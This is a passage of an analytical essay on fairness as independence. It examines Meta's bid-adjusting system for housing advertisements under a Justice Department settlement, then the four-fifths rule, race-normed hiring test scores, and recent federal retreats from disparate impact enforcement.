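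The system can also lower bids for the group that sees the advertisement too often. A multiplier of 0.8 for men reduces the advertisement's value from 6 cents to 4.8, so it loses those auctions. If the bids for women stay the same, nobody sees the advertisement, and the gap between men and women closes without any woman learning about the home.

The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts which change will bring the groups closer to their eligible ratios. This can work only if the summary carries some information about group membership. Such indirect clues make deleting sex and race from the data ineffective as a safeguard, but here they let Meta correct a disparity without labelling each person.

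### The targets

The settlement required Meta to meet staged targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. The final targets, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, required a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of larger advertisements and by estimated race for 81.0%.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers the first period, from January to April 2023. The table gives coverage for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

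| Limit on variance | First target | Result, early 2023 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, recalculated the coverage figures from totals that Meta supplied and got the same results. This check could not reveal errors in the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's process with invented data. Without the privacy noise, the average variance in those data was 5.0%, and 96.0% of advertisements were within the 10% limit. With the noise, the average rose to 6.7% and coverage fell to 85.3%. The noise therefore tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are. It also makes the figure for any single advertisement unreliable. For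 one invented advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data.

### Why predicted clicks are a poor reason to withhold news of a home

Seeing a housing advertisement takes a few seconds and may lead to a home. It seldom harms anyone, unlike a loan to someone who will default or a treatment with side effects for a healthy child. The landlord can still check applicants' incomes and references. Differences in ability to pay may justify unequal decisions later, but they are a weak reason to keep eligible people from hearing about the home. If everyone eligible has an equal claim to see the advertisement, and seeing it is worth about the same in each group, fair equality of chances leads to independence.

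A low predicted chance of clicking does little to weaken someone's claim to see a housing advertisement. The prediction depends partly on what other people have done, so a woman who urgently needs a flat may get a low score because similar users scrolled past similar advertisements. Even an accurate prediction may reflect past injustice. Meta accepts this when it explains why it looks at the outcomes of ad delivery as well as the inputs. One of its examples is that women may show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. In housing, people whom landlords have often turned away may stop responding to advertisements for certain neighbourhoods, and an algorithm that learns from their clicks will then stop showing them advertisements for homes there.

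The assumption of equal claims is only approximately true, because people who aren't looking for a home lose nothing if they miss the advertisement. If twice as many men as women in a city were looking, equal rates would spend some of the landlord's money on reaching people with no use for the advertisement. Asking users what they want would be a better response than predicting clicks. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms find out which advertisements for economic opportunities people want and act on the answers. Meta could then equalise rates among those who say they are looking for a home.

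The system also doesn't change the audience the advertiser chooses. If a landlord advertises to everyone within 15 miles of a mostly white town, the eligible audience may be mostly white, and at zero variance the people who see the ad will have the same racial mix. The settlement corrects disparities that arise after the advertiser has chosen an audience, but not the effects of residential segregation on who is in that audience.

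### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Since Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, they used six advertisements for other things: a hair product, golf, two educational programmes, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair product advertisement to reach mostly Black women and the golf one mostly white men if Meta did not intervene.

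The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not report the race of the people an advertisement reaches, so for the race tests the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two advertisements in a pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The researchers tested six advertisements separately for race and sex, three times each, for a total of 36 pairs.

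The system reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

These figures depend on an estimate of the true eligible ratios, which only Meta knows. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery ratios of the advertisements that ran with the system on, which may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But advertisements for products as different as hair care and golf ended up with similar racial mixes, which is good evidence that the system has a strong effect.

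However, advertisements with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. Part of the extra cost could come from less accurate predictions rather than the bid adjustments, because Meta also set out to stop the models that deliver these advertisements from using features that reveal protected attributes.

Meta extended the system to American employment and credit advertisements in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The government had not required this, and the settlement's targets do not apply to those categories. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement under each label to see whether the system worked as well for employment and credit as for housing. The advertisement's audience was about 43% to 44% Black with the housing label and 55% to 60% Black with the employment or credit label,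 close to the 60% to 65% without any label.

### When equal impressions do not mean equal access

Imana and colleagues make three criticisms of the settlement. The first is that it counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half of the impressions. If the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women were eligible, 10% of the men and 0.1% of the women have seen the advertisement, so selection rates in the ordinary sense are very unequal. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

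They also object that the settlement permits levelling down. Its targets limit the gap between groups but do not stop the total number of impressions from falling, so Meta can comply by lowering bids for the group that sees an advertisement more often. However, a fall in the total is levelling down only if the neglected group gains nothing, and the total can also fall because that group costs more to reach. Suppose a landlord has $20, and an impression costs 1 cent for men and 2 cents for women. Spending it all on men buys 2,000 impressions. Dividing the impressions equally buys about 667 for each sex, a third fewer in total, but women gain 667.

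The tests with the hair product suggest that levelling down does happen. In four of the six pairs, both groups that Imana and colleagues compared had fewer viewers with the system on. In another, one group lost many viewers without a corresponding gain for the other. Six small campaigns for one product cannot show how common this is among real housing advertisements. Imana and colleagues suggest a rule that the system must not reduce an advertisement's total impressions, which would guard against levelling down.

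The remaining criticism is that every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of these advertisements above the 10% limit for race, and it could choose the biggest ones. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet a target of 81% while correcting only about a fifth of impressions.

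They describe this as a possibility and do not show that Meta did it. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing advertisements. Separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns would close the gap, and the reviewer could check whether the advertisements that miss the limit are unusually large.

The settlement also treats sex and race separately, so it can miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once, as Ebadolahi points out. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an advertisement only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Half of the viewers are Black and half are female, so the variance is zero on both measures even though no Black woman has seen the advertisement.

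### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a simpler method. They divided a budget of $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then ran a single $20 campaign for the combined audience with Meta's system on, and repeated the comparison 36 times.

In the great majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black people, white people, women and men than Meta's system did for the same money. More equal delivery therefore does not have to mean higher costs and a smaller audience. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain, because an advertiser can see how much money goes to each group, whereas Meta does not report how its system changes the bids.

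Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of viewers, because some groups cost more to reach. Landlords also could not use the method directly, because Meta forbids housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender or race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers using its estimates of race. This would raise a privacy problem, because Meta would have to sort individual users by race to run a separate campaign for each group. The current system partly avoids this problem by using estimated race only to measure whole audiences.

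### Careless selection within a group

The best-known objections to independence also started with advertising. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) discuss a company that tracked people's browsing, sorted them into 66 market segments and helped a bank decide which credit cards to show them. They worry that such sorting could steer minorities towards worse offers. But they argue that equal rates are not enough to prevent unfairness, because a firm can satisfy independence and still treat individuals blatantly unfairly. For instance, it might deliberately choose members of a minority who are likely to be bad customers, then use them as evidence against the whole group.

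Hardt gives the example of a luxury hotel chain that sends a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent Black people, who are not. If the promotion reaches the same share of each group, it satisfies independence, even though it is useless to most of the Black people who receive it. This can happen without hostility if an advertiser knows whom to approach in the majority but has so little data on the minority that it is almost guessing.

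Meta's system could have zero variance and still show a flat at $3,000 a month to white users who can afford it and Black users who can't. The auction gives some protection against this, because Meta's prediction of clicks still affects which members of each group see the advertisement. But that helps only if the predictions are about as accurate for Black users as for white users. An auditor could check this by comparing the share of people reached in each group who contact the landlord.

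Dwork and colleagues propose a requirement on individuals instead. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, and D the distance between two such sets of probabilities. Fairness then requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. With one of the distances they use, if two people differ by 0.05, their chances of seeing an advertisement may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

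This requirement forbids the hotel's selection if a rich Black person and a rich white person count as similar. But someone must decide who is similar, which Dwork and colleagues regard as one of the hardest parts of their approach. For housing advertisements, everybody eligible plausibly has an equal claim to hear about the home. If so, d is 0 for every pair, everyone must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement, and independence follows on average. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that their requirement guarantees nearly equal rates only when the two groups are close together, as measured by how far the members of one group would have to shift for it to match the other.

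Where the groups are further apart, "Fairness Through Awareness" offers a way to impose equal rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible, which it calls "fair affirmative action". The paper therefore objects to independence only as a complete definition of fairness, and leaves room for it alongside a rule about individuals. An advertiser fails Black users if it picks the wrong ones to see an ad, and it does no better by reaching hardly any of them.

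### Perfect prediction and the value of a click

The other objection is that independence can rule out even a perfect prediction. Hardt applies this objection to advertising by imagining a firm that knows exactly who will buy its product. He argues that using this knowledge could hardly be discriminatory, because it reflects what people intend to buy, and interests naturally differ between groups.

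This argument is persuasive for hotel promotions, since people who would never book a room lose little if they don't see the offer. It would also have some force for housing if Meta knew exactly who would rent each flat, but Meta predicts clicks, and does so imperfectly. Even a perfect forecast would reproduce the effects of past exclusion on people's interest in a neighbourhood.

Independence also costs less here than in lending. When Meta shows a housing advertisement to people who ignore it, the landlord pays a little more per person reached, and Imana and colleagues' results with split budgets suggest that Meta could reduce this cost.

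Philosophers have also defended independence in general terms. In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines the arguments against independence made by Dwork and Hardt and their colleagues, and finds them "rather weak". He argues that independence plays a distinctive role in fairness and discusses how to balance it with other considerations.

Independence is useful for auditing housing advertisements because other tests would be hard to apply. To check separation, an auditor would need to know who would have rented the home if they had seen the advertisement, which nobody observes for the people it never reached. Clicks are available only for those who saw it, and their use as a measure is in dispute. An auditor can check independence without any of this information. Hardt himself allows that independence may be reasonable in some applications, though he thinks the case for it is subtle.

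### After court oversight

The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Its requirements bind Meta only during its term, so Meta need not keep the system running afterwards. It is unclear whether oversight ended on schedule and whether Meta still uses the system.

The restrictions on advertisers have lasted longer than the published checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest dated October 2024 and revised that December. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still bars housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender or ZIP code. But these rules cover only the advertiser's choices. Meta could keep them and stop adjusting bids, and a landlord would have no direct way to tell.

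Outsiders could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test. If an advertisement for a hair product reached the same racial mix with and without the housing label, the system would probably have stopped working.

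## Hiring tests in the United States: adjusted scores and the four-fifths rule

American officials have compared employers' selection rates by race and sex since the 1970s. In the 1980s, a government job service also adjusted the test scores it reported so that its referrals were roughly independent of race. Congress banned that practice in 1991 but kept the law on which the comparisons are based. Federal agencies have been giving up enforcement of that law since April 2025, although it remains law.

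### How unequal effects became unlawful

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. The lower courts had found no such intent at Duke Power, which required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

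This began disparate impact law in employment. An employer can defend a requirement that has unequal effects by showing that it relates to the job. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) gave employers and officials a common way to decide when a difference in selection rates was large enough to matter.

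### The four-fifths rule

To apply the rule, an official calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate. A result below four fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for a substantial difference in selection rates. EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which explains the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer who hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 50%, which is below the threshold.

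The rule allows quite large departures from independence. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, a hiring rate of 48% for Hispanic applicants meets the threshold, but a rate of 45% for American Indian applicants falls below it.

The agencies call four-fifths a rule of thumb and allow exceptions in both directions. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black selection rate is 75% of the white rate, but it would have been higher than the white rate if one of the white hires had been Black instead. Officials would not normally act on so little evidence unless the pattern continued.

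A ratio above 80% can also hide a serious difference. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The shares who remain eligible are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat this as adverse impact. The four-fifths rule is least sensitive when an employer accepts nearly everyone, because a large relative difference in rejection rates then barely changes the ratio of acceptance rates.

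The agencies also do not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That is a guess about typical procedures, and it can be wrong because equal rates by race and by sex do not guarantee equal rates for subgroups. An advertisement, for example, can reach equal shares of each race and each sex but no Black women.

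### What an employer has to justify

An employer can keep a test that has an adverse impact, without equalising its selection rates, if it can show that the test is valid, meaning that scores reflect something the job requires. Under the Guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets one of the alternatives the Guidelines allow.

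An employer can validate a test in any of three accepted ways, by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it consists of a representative sample of the job (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

The chance to justify a gap matters because even an employer who selects every qualified applicant and no one else can fail the four-fifths rule. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, the ratio of their selection rates is 60%, but the employer can easily show that the selection method predicts who can do the job. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining whether base rates differ before enforcing or relying on independence. The Guidelines do not require this check at the first step, but evidence that a test is valid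 can show that a gap in selection rates reflects a difference in ability.

An employer whose selection procedures have no adverse impact usually has no duty under the Guidelines to validate them, so the four-fifths rule does little to prevent the careless selection that Hardt and others object to.

Equal final selection rates are not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. About 54% of Black candidates passed, which was 68% of the white pass rate. The state then promoted 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white candidates. Under the Guidelines, officials usually take no action when the final result, or "bottom line", shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court ruled that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other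 Black candidates does not help someone excluded by an irrelevant test.

### Adjusting scores within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery came much closer to independence than the Guidelines did. The United States Employment Service, a network of public job offices, developed this set of 12 short tests in the 1940s to measure abilities ranging from arithmetic to finger dexterity. In the early 1980s, the service began promoting the battery for nearly every kind of job, and its offices sent employers the applicants with the highest scores.

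Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, so referring people by raw score would have excluded most Black applicants from many jobs. From 1981 the service therefore reported scores as percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are one standard deviation apart. A white applicant with the average white score would be at the 50th percentile, and a Black applicant with the same raw score would be at about the 84th.

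If an office referred everyone above the 80th percentile, it would refer about a fifth of each group. Referrals were only roughly independent of race, because the percentiles came from national samples and the applicants at a particular office could differ from those samples. Employers still chose whom to hire from the people the office referred.

In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the head of civil rights at the Justice Department, objected that the adjustment was unlawful discrimination against white applicants. The two departments agreed to wait for a study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on scientific questions.

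### What the 1989 study found

The council's committee found that the test predicted performance only modestly. Its report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, put the average correlation between scores and performance at about 0.3 after correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, with most jobs between 0.2 and 0.4. The service had relied on estimates nearer 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, differences in scores account for about 9% of the variation in performance, which means many people with low scores would do well at work.

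The committee also examined whether the test was biased against Black applicants, using 72 studies that each covered at least 50 Black workers and 50 others. Scores predicted supervisors' ratings somewhat less well for Black workers (average correlation 0.12) than for the others (0.19). But a single formula for predicting performance from scores did not generally underestimate Black workers' performance. If anything, it slightly overestimated it.

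This finding depends on the supervisors having rated workers fairly. If they rated Black workers lower than their work deserved, a test that underestimated those workers by the same amount would look accurate. The committee considered this possibility but did not base its case for adjusting scores on bias in the test.

### How an imperfect test can reject more able people in one group

The committee argued that the test's mistakes fall more heavily on able people in the lower-scoring group, even if a given score means the same thing for everybody. Suppose 70% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers can do a job well, whatever their group. The higher-scoring group has 60 high scorers and 40 low scorers, so 42 + 16 = 58 of its members are able. The lower-scoring group has 20 high scorers and 80 low scorers, so 14 + 32 = 46 are able.

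An office with 80 places could refer all the high scorers, or it could refer the top 40 people in each group and break ties at random.

| | Raw scores, group 1 | Raw scores, group 2 | Within groups, group 1 | Within groups, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People referred | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of referral if able | 72% | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| Chance of referral if not able | 43% | 11% | 29% | 33% |
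| Able share of those referred | 70% | 70% | 70% | 55% |

When the office uses raw scores, an able member of the second group is less than half as likely to be referred as an able member of the first. Ranking people within their groups almost removes this difference, but it also reduces the number of able people the office refers from 56 to 50.

The argument from measurement bias is different because it assumes that the test understates one group's ability. If the test understated the second group's ability, a low scorer from that group would be more likely to be able than a low scorer from the first, and adjusting the scores could help an employer find better workers. In this example, low scorers from both groups have a 40% chance of being able, so adjusting the scores makes the predictions worse. The justification for the adjustment is that able people from each group should have similar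 chances of being hired.

The size of the adjustment depends on how good the test is. Measure both scores and performance in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them within each group. If the groups' average scores differ by d, and a given score predicts the same performance in either group, their average performance differs by rd. Now compare people who perform equally well. Those in the lower-scoring group are further above their own group's average performance, by rd, which raises their expected score by r × rd. That makes up only part of the gap of d, so they still score lower on average by

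d − r²d = (1 − r²)d.

With r = 0.3, equally good workers from the two groups differ in average score by 91% of the original gap. Ranking people within groups removes the whole gap, which is only slightly more than this argument supports. The figure would be 75% with a correlation of 0.5 and zero with a perfect test. The case for near-independence therefore depends on the test being weak, even though the groups differ in average performance.

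The committee recommended that the service keep adjusting scores for Black and Hispanic applicants when deciding whom to refer. It also wanted employers and applicants to see each applicant's chance of performing better than average, a second figure that would not depend on race.

### The objection and the 1991 ban

The obvious objection is that two applicants with identical answers received different scores because of their race. There was no reason, based on the test, to expect better work from the Black applicant at the 84th percentile than from the white applicant at the 50th, yet the office would refer the Black applicant first. In the example above, switching to within-group ranking replaces 20 high scorers from the first group, of whom 14 are able, with 20 low scorers from the second, of whom 8 are able.

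An able white applicant with a low score could also complain that the test had misjudged him in the same way. The test misjudges 16 able people in the first group and 32 in the second, but the adjustment does nothing for the 16. The committee's comparison shows that able Black applicants as a group faced worse odds, but not that a low-scoring Black applicant had a stronger individual claim than a low-scoring white one.

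Which comparison matters depends on what justifies a referral. If it is a person's actual ability, fair equality of chances requires that able people have the same chance whatever their group. If it is the best available evidence of ability, applicants with the same score should have the same chance. I find the second view easier to defend to an applicant who loses a place, but it leaves able members of the lower-scoring group with much worse odds as long as employers rely on a weak test.

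Congress settled the legal question in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars anyone selecting or referring applicants from adjusting employment test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers both separate cut-offs on raw scores and a common cut-off on within-group percentiles, which have the same effect.

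The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had made workers prove that a challenged practice lacked a business justification. Congress put that burden back on employers. Under the Act, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

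An employer may therefore have to replace a poor test that has unequal effects, but cannot legally keep it and adjust the scores by race.

### Four-fifths in automated hiring

Companies that sell hiring software now treat the four-fifths rule as a design target rather than a warning sign. Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined the public claims of 18 such companies in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020). Some described building a model, comparing its selection rates across groups, and removing or reweighting features until the ratio between the rates was acceptable. The finished model applies the same formula and cut-off to everyone, so developers hope it avoids the ban on adjusted scores.

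This practice enforces independence during training, with a tolerance of 20%. It can improve a model if the features it removes have little to do with the job. But a developer who aims only at the ratio may also remove useful information. A model that passes the four-fifths rule on the developer's test data may also fail it on a particular employer's applicants.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing Title VII requirements could apply to adverse impact in AI selection tools. It warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool even if another company had designed it, and that meeting the four-fifths rule would not always be enough. The commission removed the document from its website in January 2025.

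New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary that includes an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The ratio is calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 50%.

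When a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 82%. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, and these include 8% of the men and 2% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 25%.

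Few employers published audit reports at first. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 reports. The law gives employers much discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the employers without published reports were breaking it.

### What federal agencies have done since April 2025

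In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when enforcing anti-discrimination law. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute.

The effect has been greatest where disparate impact existed only in agency rules. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII but not to Title VI. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Education Department did the same on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department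 rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The change matters most for school discipline, since schools suspend and expel Black students more often than other students.

The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses. Under the rule, a patient who objects to a tool like the hospital's cost score can no longer expect the department to treat the tool's unequal effects as a violation of Title VI.

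In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed its disparate impact regulations. Fair housing groups sued over the changes in May 2026, ABC News reports. The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims by early August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

In September 2025 the employment commission decided to close investigations that relied on disparate impact alone, leaving the affected workers to sue on their own. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the doctrine was constitutional as the commission applied it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), rejecting the commission's reading and calling the Guidelines unlawful.

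The commission has since withdrawn related documents. The law firm Ogletree reports that the commission rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

Another proposal would make selection rates harder to study. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers and unions state the race and sex of their workers or members. These reports do not show who applied, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them, but they can help identify employers and unions whose selection rates may need study. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that the vote was two to one and that the reporting requirement remains in effect until the commission considers public comments and issues a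 final rule.

The Guidelines have not been repealed, but the commission has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Labor Department has a separate copy of the Guidelines in its regulations, which was still there in June 2026 according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

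### What the agencies cannot change

Title VII still makes an employer liable for an unjustified disparate impact, because Congress put the three-step test into the statute. Workers can sue under Title VII without the commission's support. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the commission.

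Courts may still adopt the Justice Department's reasoning. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect legal challenges to disparate impact doctrine based on the department's arguments.

Derek Mobley brought a private lawsuit over automated hiring against the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its system. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his claim of disparate impact by age to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. That claim rests on a separate age discrimination statute, which the Justice Department's opinion expressly leaves aside.

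Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the employer intended. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, also cover disparate impact. The 1991 federal ban on adjusted scores still applies in both states.

### Does the doctrine push employers towards quotas?

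The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the system pushes employers to equalise selection rates across groups. Nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so almost any employer could have to defend itself, which is expensive. The Guidelines list 34 pieces of information as essential for a study showing that a test predicts performance. Equalising the rates may be cheaper, so the Office calls the system a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". It concludes that the system is unconstitutional, since the government may not press employers to discriminate in ways that the Constitution forbids the government itself.

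Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, which 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) passed. The Black candidates' pass rate was 54% of the white candidates' rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit from Black candidates, and firefighters who had done well sued instead. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. An employer therefore may not discard a test only because it fails the four-fifths rule, but the case shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to act on race.

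Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the commission from 2021 to 2025, rejects the charge in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact and protects workers of every race and sex. She describes the doctrine as a check on whether a test measures what the job requires. In a case the commission settled in 2021, a trucking company had turned down women because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) lists unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks and AI résumé reviews as other screens that can keep out qualified people.

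The pressure towards quotas depends largely on how hard it is to justify a good test. An employer that can do so cheaply has little reason to match hiring rates across groups. The complaint about 34 items therefore has some force, particularly for small firms, but it supports simpler rules of evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel goes much further. It would require only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job.

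The Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The lawyers reply that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. They would keep disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate, and they accept that unequal selection rates can be evidence of it.

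That reading fits poorly with automated hiring. A model trained on past decisions can exclude a group without anyone at the company intending it, and Burrows notes that even the employer may be unable to explain why the model rejects someone. Asking about intent would then reveal little, but checking whether the model's scores predict good work could show that the tool is useless. An employer can only partly check this from its own records, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

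The opinion also creates a problem for developers who design tests to meet the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer may be breaking the law by dropping a feature because it keeps the ratio below 80%, but would not be if the reason were that the feature does not predict job performance. Evidence about job performance would protect the developer under either side's reading of Title VII.
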